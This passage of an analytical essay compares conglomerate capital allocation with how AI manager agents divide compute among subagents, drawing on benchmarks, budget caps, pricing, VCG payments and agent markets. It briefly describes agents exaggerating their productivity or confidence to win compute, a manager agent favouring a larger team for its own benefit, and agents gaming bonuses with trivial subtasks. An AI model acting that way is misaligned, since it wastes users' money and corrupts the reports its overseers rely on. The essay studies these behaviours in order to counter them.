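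Studies of capital spending also leave out acquisitions. In later research on manufacturing, Maksimovic and Phillips found that conglomerates and stand-alone companies spent similar amounts on their existing plants, but conglomerates bought other companies' plants much more often. A conglomerate that expands a strong division by buying a competitor's factory may therefore appear to underinvest in it. This could explain why Ozbas and Scharfstein found underinvestment in strong divisions.

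Researchers can compare the same division before and after it separates from its parent company. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein (2002) found that divisions' investment responded more to q after they became independent. A constant error in q would affect both periods equally, so it wouldn't explain the change. But companies don't choose at random when to separate a division. Colak and Whited (2005) found that separated divisions tended to be in fast-growing industries and to have had recent profit surprises. After adjusting for such differences, they concluded that breaking up had not caused the improvement.

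### Evidence that headquarters picks winners

Maksimovic and Phillips avoided q in a 2002 study of American manufacturing. They used government data on individual plants to build about 270,000 yearly records of divisions from 1977 to 1992. They measured a division's productivity by comparing its plants' output with what other plants in the industry would have produced from the same labour, materials, energy and capital.

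Productive divisions grew faster, especially when demand in their industry rose. A division grew more slowly if its company's divisions in other industries were more productive, and more slowly still if demand was rising in those industries. This pattern is the opposite of subsidizing weak divisions. Conglomerates also cut their minor divisions sharply in recessions.

Some of the conglomerates later dropped at least a quarter of their divisions. Before they did, a division's growth was not clearly related to the rest of the company's productivity, so they seem to have been worse at moving resources. But Maksimovic and Phillips found no sign that these companies systematically expanded unproductive divisions at the expense of productive ones.

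These results are strong evidence of which way resources move, but weaker evidence of how much. The chief executive who splits 10 units into 2.25 and 7.75 still gives most of the capital to the strong division, and may well give it more when demand rises. She would look efficient in a test that measured only whether better divisions grow faster, so a modest cross-subsidy is consistent with what Maksimovic and Phillips found.

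New airline routes provided another test that does not rely on q. Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, found that when a new route shortened the trip between headquarters and a plant, investment in the plant rose by 8 to 9 percent and its productivity by 1.3 to 1.4 percent. Managers could visit and monitor the plant more easily, which made it more attractive to invest in.

*Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* (Giroud and Mueller, 2015) traced where the resources for such a plant came from. In companies that had difficulty raising money, headquarters took capital and workers from other plants, mainly those that were less productive, far away or outside the core business, and the company's overall productivity rose. Companies that could raise money easily showed no such effect, presumably because they could expand one plant without shrinking another. As Stein's model assumes,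 headquarters favored the more promising plants when resources were limited.

Conglomerates may be especially useful when outside markets work badly. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that American conglomerates shifted resources between industries in response to trouble in the financial sector, partly offsetting outside investors' failure to do so. In their model, conglomerates also have a drawback, because managers prefer to spread money evenly. A company can therefore misallocate some capital every year and still be valuable in a crisis.

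Scharfstein himself helped produce some of the evidence for winner-picking. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs through clinical trials. Small companies, which typically had only one drug to develop, were more likely to move it from the first phase of trials to the second, but their drugs then did much worse. The pattern was clearest among small companies with large cash reserves. Companies with several drugs abandoned the poor ones more readily. Managers of a single-product company have reason to continue a project because ending it may mean ending the company, while a company with several projects can move its money and people to a better one.

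Khanna and Tice (2001) found something similar among discount retailers facing competition from Wal-Mart. Diversified retailers moved money away from failing discount stores and decided more quickly whether to stay in a market. But their discount businesses were already more productive, so better managers may explain their better decisions.

### Where cross-subsidies are most likely

Research gives good reason to think that headquarters moves money between divisions. Studies also find fairly consistently that, on the usual measures, conglomerates' investment follows industry opportunities less closely than that of stand-alone companies. Whether this difference represents wasted capital is unsettled. In 2024, Dai and colleagues still cited evidence on both sides, and suggested that a realistic model should include a headquarters that tries to maximise value and division managers who lobby.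 In their model, even a loyal headquarters would not allocate capital by q alone.

The narrower claim that weak divisions receive too much capital has less support, because the studies that found this are vulnerable to errors in measuring q, and later studies found mainly that strong divisions received too little.

The case is strongest for companies whose top managers own few shares. Scharfstein found a larger effect in such companies in the 1979 data, as did Ozbas and Scharfstein in their data. Measurement error alone doesn't easily explain this, because errors in q don't obviously depend on who owns the shares. It still could, since managers probably own smaller stakes in very large companies, whose divisions may also be harder to classify.

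The risk also seems higher when divisions are very unequal or unrelated. The retailers and drug developers that reallocated well ran fairly similar businesses or projects, which headquarters could compare more easily. Small divisions are more exposed than large ones, perhaps because a transfer can greatly change a small division's budget while costing the rest of the company little.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty with manager agents by repeating a task with a different compute budget. They can't repeat a company's year to see how a different capital budget would have changed it.

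## How well manager agents divide a fixed compute budget

An experimenter can check how well a manager agent divided a fixed budget by rerunning the same task with the same total and a different split.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, tested how well single agents, rather than managers, divide a fixed compute budget. They gave each model six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget to cover all six. They had also run the model on each problem alone at several budget levels to estimate roughly how its chance of success rose with compute. From these results they worked out the best division of the same total. In 72 comparisons across six leading models, the best division beat the model's own in 71 and tied in the other. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with tools and a fifth of its usual budget, solved an average of 2.6 of six programming problems,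 when it would have solved 4.9 with the best division.

The best division relies on hindsight about which problems the model can solve, so no manager agent could match it. An even split needs less knowledge, but it beat the model's own division for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both counts) when they had no tools and 80 percent of their usual budget. That test slightly favours the even split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within a sixth of the budget. A model's general ability did not predict how well it divided compute.

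### Estimating returns before dividing the money

The six problems were independent, but a manager agent's subtasks often depend on each other. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studied a programming system with four phases: planning, breaking the plan into parts, writing the code and revising it. Before the work starts, a language model acting as manager estimates what each phase would gain from more money, and an algorithm then divides the budget.

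The model estimates how many tokens would bring a phase to about half its potential quality, how many would bring it to about 90 percent, and how much the phase could contribute at most. ZEBRA fits a curve to these answers:

*f*(*x*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bx*))

Here *x* is spending on the phase, *a* is the most the phase can contribute, and *b* sets how quickly returns diminish. *b* can be calculated as ln 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens needed to reach half of *a*, or as ln 10/*m*, where *m* is the number needed to reach 90 percent. The two values rarely agree, so ZEBRA uses their geometric mean. It also converts tokens to dollars, because the phases use models with different prices.

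The marginal return on this curve is *ab*e^(−*bx*). The algorithm picks a trial cutoff and funds each phase until its marginal return falls to that cutoff. A phase whose first dollar returns less than the cutoff gets nothing. The algorithm raises the cutoff if the phases together would cost more than the budget, lowers it if they would cost less, and stops when they use exactly the budget.

Suppose planning can contribute at most 0.5 and needs 1,000 tokens to get halfway and 3,000 to reach 90 percent. Revision can contribute 0.9 but needs 4,000 and 12,000. If tokens cost the same in both phases, the best division is:

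| Total tokens | Planning | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1,480 | 1,520 |
| 10,000 | 2,880 | 7,120 |

In the earlier example, the weak and strong subagents should share compute in the ratio 1 to 9 whatever the total budget. With these curves the right ratio changes with the total, so a manager agent that always uses the same percentages will divide most budgets wrongly.

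One version of ZEBRA adds up the phases' contributions. Another multiplies them, on the view that one bad phase can spoil the whole program. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen compared both with simply asking the same model to name a budget for each phase. They used 150 programming tasks, with 15 runs of each task for every method and budget. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the score without a budget limit:

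| Budget, as a share of normal cost | Model names the budgets | ZEBRA, adding | ZEBRA, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (50 easy tasks only) | 94.5 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 88.1 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| 80% | 94.3 | 98.1 | 97.5 |

At the two larger budgets, the advantage came from the medium and hard tasks. On easy tasks, almost any split worked until the budget became very tight.

When the model set the budgets itself, it assigned about a quarter of the total to writing code and half to revision, regardless of the task or the size of the total. At half the normal cost, ZEBRA assigned revision 30 to 45 percent on easy tasks and 61 to 66 percent on harder ones. The model set its budgets before any phase began, so nothing that happened during a phase could have increased that phase's share.

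The model seems to have been better at estimating returns than at acting on them. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen gave it ZEBRA's fitted curves and asked it to set the budgets, it scored 0.498 at half the normal cost, compared with 0.504 without the curves and 0.540 for the algorithm with the same curves. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help either. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but ZEBRA also did better when the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the estimates.

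Some of ZEBRA's lead may come from spending more. At 80 percent of normal cost, it spent 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.4 cents when the model set the budgets, because the model assigned money to phases that could not use it. The cleanest comparison is at half the normal cost, where the multiplying version and the model both spent about 1.1 cents.

Estimating the curves also takes compute, which the main results leave out of the budget. With the budget set at half of normal spending, estimation made up about 29 percent of everything ZEBRA spent. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen counted it against the budget, ZEBRA still won at 80 percent of normal spending, but at 50 percent its lead on research questions was no longer significant. A much simpler rule did nearly as well on the programming tasks. It gave each phase the same share that phase had used when there was no limit, which requires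 records of past runs but no estimates.

### Choosing one step at a time

ZEBRA fixes the whole division in advance. A manager agent that decides as it goes can learn from early results, but it may use so much compute on early steps that too little is left for later ones. *FutureWeaver* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores each possible step on both its immediate promise and what the manager could still do with the compute left afterwards.

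FutureWeaver first runs 30 practice questions to find how much of the budget each subagent usually uses and which combinations tend to succeed. A language model turns recurring combinations into ready-made routines, such as searching the web and then browsing the results. On a new question, the manager agent proposes several next steps, scores each by adding two numbers, and takes the step with the highest total. The first number is √(*s* × *p*), where *s* is the share of proposals that chose the same subagent or routine and *p* is the success rate of similar practice runs. For the second, the manager sketches possible continuations without running them and discards any that would exceed the remaining budget. Each step's second number is its share of the continuations that are left.

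Suppose three of five proposals choose a single search, which succeeded in 40 percent of similar practice runs. The other two choose a routine with several searchers, which uses more of the budget but succeeded in 90 percent. The single search gets a first score of 0.49 and the routine gets 0.60. When the remaining budget is large enough for every continuation, each proposal's second score is 0.20, so the routine has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.69. When little budget remains, the routine's second score might fall to 0.11 and the single search's rise to 0.26. The single search then has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.71.

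Jung and colleagues tested the method on GAIA, the benchmark of research questions, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the manager agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Budget per question | Ordinary manager agent | With routines and told its budget | FutureWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 35.8 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| $0.30 | 35.8 | 42.0 | 44.4 |
| $0.40 | 35.8 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| $0.50 | 35.8 | 43.2 | 48.2 |

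At the largest budget, a version of FutureWeaver that only looked ahead scored 46.9, and one that judged only immediate promise scored 44.4. On a second research benchmark and a programming benchmark, FutureWeaver led the budget-aware manager by about one point at the largest budgets.

The other manager agents left much of the larger budgets unspent, while FutureWeaver spent more of the money. Its higher scores may therefore come from spending more as well as from dividing the budget better. The unspent money is also weak evidence against the idea that manager agents always spend up to their cap.

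### Compute for the manager agent itself

A manager agent uses compute too, so part of its job is to divide the budget between its own reasoning and its subagents. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, compared the benefit of letting the manager reason before acting with the benefit of larger subagents. Their manager agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, directed subagents that searched the web, ran code and read files. Its scores on GAIA were:

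| Size of subagents | Manager doesn't reason first | Manager reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 7.9 | 23.0 |
| 8 billion | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| 32 billion | 13.3 | 23.6 |

When only the subagents reasoned, with 8 billion parameters each, the score was 15.8. Subagent reasoning added about six seconds per question, while manager reasoning added less than one, because a manager that planned first needed fewer steps. Across all the benchmarks, the manager's average number of tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1 per question.

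These results suggest that poor planning limited this system more than weak subagents did. They don't show that a manager agent should keep most of a budget for itself. Żywot and colleagues switched reasoning on or off and changed the size of the subagents, but they did not hold total compute fixed and shift it between the manager and the subagents. The results therefore can't show which of the two should get additional tokens once the manager has already reasoned for a while.

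Some of the benefit came from the manager solving problems itself, not from better management. On competition mathematics, reasoning by the manager raised the score from 20 to 55, but the manager also stopped calling tools. GAIA is better evidence about delegation because many of its questions require searching or reading files. Still, a manager agent could cite results like these to justify taking a large share of the budget, much as a head office might cite the need for better planning to justify hiring more staff.

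### Even division

Economists usually attribute cross-subsidies in companies to conflicts of interest between headquarters and the divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) argue in *Corporate Capital Allocation* that cross-subsidies reflect a more general tendency among managers to allocate capital evenly, which would produce them even without lobbying.

If managers lean toward equal shares, a division can get more capital because the company counts it as several units. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Splitting 10 units of compute evenly between the weak and strong subagents produces an output of 8.9. If the manager agent instead divides the weak subagent's job among three subagents and gives all four subagents 2.5 units each, the weak job gets 7.5 units. Output then falls to about 7.5, assuming the weak job's overall returns are unchanged. A manager agent decides how to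 break up a task, so it could create this problem without detecting it.

Companies may also have good reasons to divide capital fairly evenly. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* interprets relatively even budgets as a credible way for headquarters to communicate with its divisions. This reason hardly applies to short-lived subagents.

Dividing a budget evenly can give worse results when one part of a job matters most. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) describes attempts to improve four parts of the software around an agent, using a fixed number of trial runs. Dividing 64 runs evenly raised the agent's success rate from 0.642 to 0.657, while putting all 64 into the most valuable part raised it to 0.724. Putting only 32 runs into that part raised it to 0.761, so the exact figures are noisy. Only this last gain was statistically significant. The researchers chose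 the splits, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents prefer to divide a budget evenly.

In other tasks, an even split is close to the best one. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested a system that answers research questions in three phases, and equal shares did as well as ZEBRA, which chose 31, 39 and 30 percent. Giving every subtask a small, equal amount first can also show which ones deserve more. Wang and colleagues made three models look at all six problems before using more compute on any of them. This helped all three models on programming, where tests give clear feedback, but sometimes hurt on mathematics and abstract reasoning.

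Language models use rules of thumb when they divide money. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, 89 to 100 percent of the portfolio shares that models recommended without web search were multiples of five. Round shares aren't necessarily equal, though, since a split of 90 and 10 percent is as round as one of 50 and 50.

In the tests closest to a manager agent's job, models favored some phases or problems over others instead of dividing compute equally. In the programming tests, the model that set its own budgets gave revision about four times as much as planning. On research questions, it gave two thirds to the first phase and about 11 percent to the last. In *R³-Bench*, models without tools tended to use more compute on whichever problem came first. Under the tighter budget, the first of six problems took between 21 and 53 percent of the output that the researchers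 could attribute to a specific problem, although the order was random. Both habits can produce a cross-subsidy by moving compute to where it is less useful.

### Continuing to fund failing work

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already invested in it. Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, documented this escalation of commitment in the 1970s. His subjects put the most new money into a failing division when they had made the original investment themselves. Past spending should affect the decision only if it has reduced the work that remains. If a job needs 10 units of compute and has already used 8, finishing it takes only 2 more, which may be a better use of those 2 units than a new job with a higher total return.

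Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave a version of Staw's task to o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. The model chose one of two company divisions to receive $10 million for research, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave the division it had chosen an average of $14.4 million after good results but only $4.7 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first choice, the model gave that division slightly more after bad results, an average of $5.2 million. Staw found the opposite pattern in people.

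In another scenario, the same model gave a failing division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. The prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed the division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation, but the stock options give the executive a private benefit from funding the division. A model that played the role faithfully might favour the division even if it had never received any money before.

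Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the investment. The pairs escalated in 99.2 percent of cases when they decided as equals and in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other advised. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share of money for one division is 0.46 in one group, 0.99 in the other and 0.49 overall, but the groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The result would be worrying for teams of agents, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

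Other tests of models have produced conflicting results. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned past spending. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, under any of twelve conditions, while the effect in people was about 35 percentage points. But those scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, which a manager agent usually has to work out for itself.

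Agents seem to be bad at dividing a fixed compute budget. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether models could predict during a task if they would finish within budget. In runs of a box-pushing puzzle that eventually failed, models that had used 60 percent of the budget still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time. They predicted success much less often only in the last fifth of the run. A manager agent that made the same mistake would keep giving compute to a failing subagent even if it gave no weight to the compute already used. In a simple example from Żywot and colleagues, a manager agent that did not reason before acting called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns.

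Good answers to investment puzzles may not carry over to real work either. *AllocBench* (2026) gave models a limited budget and a stream of cases, and it made sense to wait to commit any budget until they saw which kinds of case recurred. Claude Opus 4.8 committed at first sight 4 percent of the time when the task was abstract, but 99 percent of the time when the same task was about using tools. Three other models changed in the same direction. The rational choices that o4-mini made as an investor are therefore weak evidence about how a manager agent would fund its subagents.

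Agents can also misallocate compute by giving up too soon, which is the opposite of escalation. Wang and colleagues examined the problems that models with tools missed but could have solved under the best division of the budget. When the budget was tight, four of the six models most often missed these problems because they had spent the budget on others. With a looser budget, four of the six most often missed them because they stopped after partial progress.

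*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) comes closest to testing how a manager agent divides compute among its subagents. A GPT-5.4 manager agent had 50 model calls, including its subagents' calls, to write a program and prove it correct. If its first subagent failed after ten turns, the manager could give that subagent more turns or launch another with new advice. It launched another in 100 cases and continued the first in 70. The new subagents solved 18 percent of their problems, and the continued ones solved 49 percent.

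There is no sign of escalation in these numbers, since the manager abandoned most failed attempts and those it continued did well. But that doesn't mean it should have continued more often, because, as Yao points out, it was more likely to continue subagents that were already close to a proof. It may have been right both to continue those attempts and to abandon the others.

Other results suggest that the manager did interrupt useful work. A single agent with the same 50 calls solved 95 percent of the problems, compared with 88 percent for the manager and its subagents, and the gap was wider on the hardest group. Yao attributes the gap to the manager breaking up long attempts that needed to continue. Starting again also adds work. In an earlier version, new subagents that began without the previous one's notes searched the mathematical library 15 times on average, while continued subagents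 searched it about twice.

None of these studies measures whether a manager agent keeps giving compute to a subagent because that subagent has already used a lot. A direct test would have the manager choose which of two unfinished subagents gets the next unit of compute, when both are equally likely to succeed but one has used 8 units and the other 2. To confirm that they are equally likely to succeed, the experimenter could save both subagents just before the choice and run each forward many times.

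## Which remedies from companies work on manager agents

Companies limit overspending and lobbying by rationing capital, charging divisions for what they use and having outsiders check the results. Developers of agent products already ration compute, and researchers have tried versions of the other remedies on AI agents. No remedy prevents every failure. A cap on total spending, for instance, doesn't stop a manager agent from dividing the money badly.

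### Fixed budgets

In Stein's model, even an executive who prefers a larger company can't overspend in total, because the company's capital is fixed. A cap on a manager agent's spending works similarly. It limits the bill whether the agent overspends because compute is free to it or because it prefers a large team, so a developer can use the cap without knowing the cause.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, describes three caps:

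| Cap on | Default | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents | 3 | Subagents in the lowest layer do their work themselves |
| Subagents running at once | 20 | The software usually refuses to launch another until one finishes |
| Spending | None | The software refuses new subagents, stops those in the background and ends the run |

Only the spending cap limits the total bill, because a manager agent can launch 20 subagents, wait for them to finish and launch 20 more. With Opus 5, Claude Code's standard prompt includes an instruction not to launch subagents unless asked. Anthropic recommends setting the caps as well, because the instruction only influences the model's behavior, while the software enforces the caps regardless of what the model does.

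By default, OpenAI also caps Codex at six open agent threads and prevents subagents from launching their own subagents. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens or working time for a whole run or for particular agents, but a run has no cap unless the programmer sets one. Many companies don't use such controls. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies in which 30 percent relied on built-in caps or throttling and another 21 percent only checked the logs afterwards.

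The main drawback of a cap is that tasks differ. Suppose the two subagents from the earlier example sometimes get an easy task, on which compute adds half as much value, and sometimes a hard one, on which it adds twice as much. A manager agent with free compute divides its budget well but always spends all of it:

| Task | Best total | Net value at the best total | Net value with a cap of 10 | Net value with a cap of 40 |
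|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | −10 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hard | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

No single cap suits all three. A user could set a different cap for each task, but would need to know how hard each task was and might have to rely on the manager agent's estimate. The user would then be like Niskanen's sponsor, who depends on the bureau for information about costs.

The extra compute that a cap rules out can improve results, but not by enough to justify its cost. In *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), GPT-5.2 attempted the same 50 programming tasks in two setups. With a tight time limit and simple software, it solved 24 and used 4.4 million tokens. With twice the time and better software, it solved 35 and used 321 million. Each additional solution took an average of about 29 million tokens, compared with about 180,000 per solution in the first setup.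 The software changed along with the time limit, so the gain wasn't due to the larger budget alone.

A hard cap can also waste the tokens already used, because the run may end before the manager agent has combined its subagents' work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer version, in which the model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to set priorities and finish in time. This budget should help an agent that is trying to save tokens, but it is only advisory, so it wouldn't restrain one that prefers to be large.

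### Charging for compute

An internal price lets the total resources a manager agent uses vary with the task. An agent that is charged 0.5 a unit and has no preference for size chooses 2.5 units for the easy task, 10 for the ordinary one and 40 for the hard one, without being told which is which. This only works if the charge affects the agent's choices, for instance because its training reward includes cost.

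A price can even offset a preference for size. The agent in the earlier example gets a private benefit of 0.15 from every unit of compute it controls, so when it pays 0.5 per unit, it acts as if compute cost 0.35. If the developer charges it 0.65 instead, it acts as if compute cost 0.5 and chooses the right total. But the developer would have to measure the private benefit to set that surcharge, and nobody has done this for a manager agent.

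If the charge per subagent is too high, the manager agent delegates too little. In the earlier example of one to four subagents, the second adds 0.10 to the chance of success and the third adds 0.04. Any charge between those two figures leads the manager to choose two subagents, which is the right number, so the charge doesn't have to be exact. At a charge of 0.11, however, the manager uses only one subagent, and the user's net value falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

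Setting the price too low can do more harm than setting it too high. On the ordinary task, doubling the price from 0.5 to 1 cuts the total from 10 units to 2.5 and the user's net value from 5 to 3.75. Halving the price from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the total to 40 units and reduces the net value to zero. In this example, a developer who is unsure of the right price would do better to set it a little high.

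Some systems use an adjustable penalty instead of a real price. *Agora* (2026) auctions parts of a task among agents and penalises each agent's stated confidence using a combined measure of the agent's price and speed. A setting called cost sensitivity sets the size of the penalty. When it is high, cheap or fast agents win unless an expensive one is much more confident. For each part of the task, the auction must query every eligible agent separately about its confidence, so 20 parts and six agents could require 120 queries before any work begins.

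An agent can make bad decisions even when the price is correct if it can't predict what it will get for its money. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to estimate their chances on 93 programming tasks and how many tokens they would use. GPT-5.2 gave itself a 63 percent chance on average but solved 81 percent of the tasks. In a simulated auction with a $2 penalty for failure, a model with a 63 percent chance of success would need to be paid $1.16 to break even before the cost of tokens, compared with $0.48 for a model with an 81 percent chance. No buyer in the simulation paid more than a dollar, and GPT-5.2 won 5 percent of its auctions.

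The same model predicted it would use about 2,900 tokens per task but used about 25,000. If a manager agent made both mistakes, the first would lead it to delegate too little and the second to delegate too much. Charging the manager agent for its spending also can't correct exaggerated reports from its subagents.

### Making honest requests worthwhile

Economists have a payment rule for that problem, called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes it in three steps. Each participant reports how much it would gain from every possible allocation. The mechanism then picks the allocation with the highest reported total. Each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others.

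Suppose the two subagents are competing for a fixed 10 units of compute, and each cares about its own output minus what it pays. If both are honest, the weak one gets 1 unit and the strong one gets 9 and produces 9. Without the weak subagent, the strong one would get all 10 units and produce 9.49. The weak subagent therefore pays the difference, 0.49. By the same reasoning, the strong one pays 2.16. The table shows what happens if the weak subagent reports twice its true productivity:

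| Report by the weak subagent | Compute it gets | Its true output | Its payment | Left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Doubled | 3.08 | 1.75 | 1.59 | 0.16 |

By exaggerating, the weak subagent gets more compute but loses more than it gains. It is always left with the two subagents' combined output minus 9.49. It can't change the 9.49, so it does best when the combined output is as high as possible, which happens when it reports honestly.

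This assumes that the payment matters to the subagent. If it doesn't, the weak subagent exaggerates, because doing so raises its output from 1.00 to 1.75. It still gains by doubling its report if it gives the payment less than about two thirds of the weight it gives its own output. A subagent that exists for one task has no later use for credits, so an account balance wouldn't restrain it. The developer would have to subtract the payment from its reward during training. Payments are more likely to work on another vendor's agent, since the vendor cares about money.

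Models sometimes respond to payoffs that exist only in a prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents exaggerated much less when payment rules cancelled the benefit of being selected. But a prompt may also change what an agent appears to want. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems, contends that VCG fails when preferences depend on the prompt, because the theory assumes they are fixed. It recommends simpler mechanisms in which an agent needs to look only a couple of steps ahead to see that honesty is in its interest.

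VCG also collects payments, which total 2.65 in the example. If the manager agent kept them, it would gain a private benefit from size. Adding a second weak subagent would raise total output by only 0.49 but increase the payments to about 3.50, because more subagents would be competing for the same compute. The payments should therefore go to the user or not count toward the manager agent's reward.

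Two existing payment schemes may reduce lobbying, but neither prevents the hardest case, in which a manager agent asks the user for too large a total. *IEMAS* (2026) uses VCG payments to match clients' requests with agents, but the payments only keep the clients honest. It assumes that the agents' costs are accurate because its own software measures them. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) addresses the sellers' honesty by settling payments after evaluating the result, so a model that promises too much can end up worse off.

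### Rewarding what each subagent adds

The honest weak subagent keeps 0.51, which is also how much it raises the team's output, from 9.49 to 10. A developer can use that difference directly as a reward, which researchers call a difference reward. It equals the team's actual output minus what the output would have been if a default action had replaced the agent's own. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Wolpert and Tumer.

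The weak subagent's measured contribution depends on what happens to its compute when it is removed. If the strong subagent gets the compute, the weak one's contribution is 0.51. If nobody does, the contribution appears to be 1.00, because the calculation ignores what the strong subagent could have done with the extra unit. Subtracting the unit's price of 0.5 gives 0.50, which is close to the correct value of 0.51.

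A difference reward gives no credit for work that leaves the final answer unchanged, so it could prevent some of the tricks that Kimi K2.5's bonuses made possible, such as handing out trivial subtasks.

A manager agent could also use the differences to decide which subagents to dismiss, but it would have to recalculate them after each dismissal. In the earlier example with four subagents, removing any one lowers the chance of success by 0.01, which is less than its cost of 0.05, so a manager that didn't recalculate would wrongly dismiss all four. After the first dismissal, each of the remaining three adds 0.04, so another should go. Each of the last two then adds 0.10 and should stay.

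Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove more generally that when agents interact, each agent's contribution must depend on which others are present. They also prove that rewarding only the agent whose work the system selects pushes each agent to win selection at its competitors' expense, much as division managers compete for capital. Giving every agent the team's reward avoids this, but that reward is noisy because it also reflects the other agents' luck. In training with nine agents, the agents learned faster from a signal based on contributions than from a shared reward.

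The obvious way to measure each subagent's contribution is to rerun the task without it, which means six extra runs for six subagents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers this too computationally demanding for long outputs and builds baselines that need less computation, many of which it can compute from the original run. Because results also vary by chance, detecting a difference of a few percentage points takes more than one pair of runs.

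Removing an agent may also disrupt the rest of the team. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tried difference rewards on agents that each described one region of an X-ray for another agent to combine. The combining agent normally had every description, so any drop in quality when one was missing depended partly on how well it handled the unfamiliar situation, as well as on the missing agent's contribution.

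Difference rewards are best suited to subagents that do little useful work. They don't discourage a manager agent from keeping such subagents unless keeping them also lowers the manager's own reward.

### Replacing the manager with a market

If the manager agent is the problem, a developer could remove it and let agents bid for work. The case for this draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered through an economy, but that prices could put it to use.

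*Why Coase needs Hayek*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon by a co-author of *MarketBench*, tested a strong model working alone, a manager agent and a market on 15 handwritten tasks. The manager agent split each task among three workers, put the result through a critical review and revised it. In the market, three models bid for each task, and another could try if the first one failed.

| Method | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Average on the five reasoning tasks |
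|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Manager agent | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |

The manager agent cost four times as much as the market and did worse. But the averages imply that the market's entire lead came from the five reasoning tasks and that the manager did at least about as well on the other ten. Much of the lead may come from a single probability problem that only the market solved. The market was also poor at assigning programming work, and four of 15 runs had no bidder. Strange Loop Canon acknowledges the small sample and suggests that the market gained mainly from letting a different model retry.

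The experiment is weak evidence that manager agents choose to overspend, because the procedure required splitting the work, reviewing it and revising it. A manager agent that was allowed to answer easy questions itself might have cost much less.

In the larger *MarketBench* test, Fradkin and Krishnan compared a market of six models with GPT-5.2 working alone on 50 programming tasks, allowing two attempts at each. The market solved 29 and GPT-5.2 solved 24, a difference that could easily be chance. They then replaced the bidding with a single model that assigned each task to one of the same six workers. This central router solved 27 tasks, while a second run of the market solved 23. The two market runs differed by six tasks, more than either differed from the router, so the test doesn't establish whether bidding or central assignment is better. It suggests that much of the market's lead over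 GPT-5.2 in the first run came from having six different models.

The second market did worse mainly because Gemini 3 Pro bid aggressively, won many tasks and performed poorly on them. Markets can therefore reward exaggeration as easily as a manager agent can. When each model received a summary of its own past success rate and overconfidence before bidding, the market solved 28 tasks.

The strongest results for markets come from Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. Their agents buy a half-finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent, and the last one collects the reward for a correct answer. An agent therefore profits by leaving the task in a state that others will pay for. The comparison is with a central agent that chooses each step:

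| Task | Central agent, same small model | Central agent, larger model | Market of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research across separate document collections | 48.4% for 0.035¢ | 78.8% for 1.060¢ | 73.4% for 0.102¢ |
| Questions that combine two documents | 84.8% for 0.042¢ | 91.2% for 1.677¢ | 85.0% for 0.344¢ |

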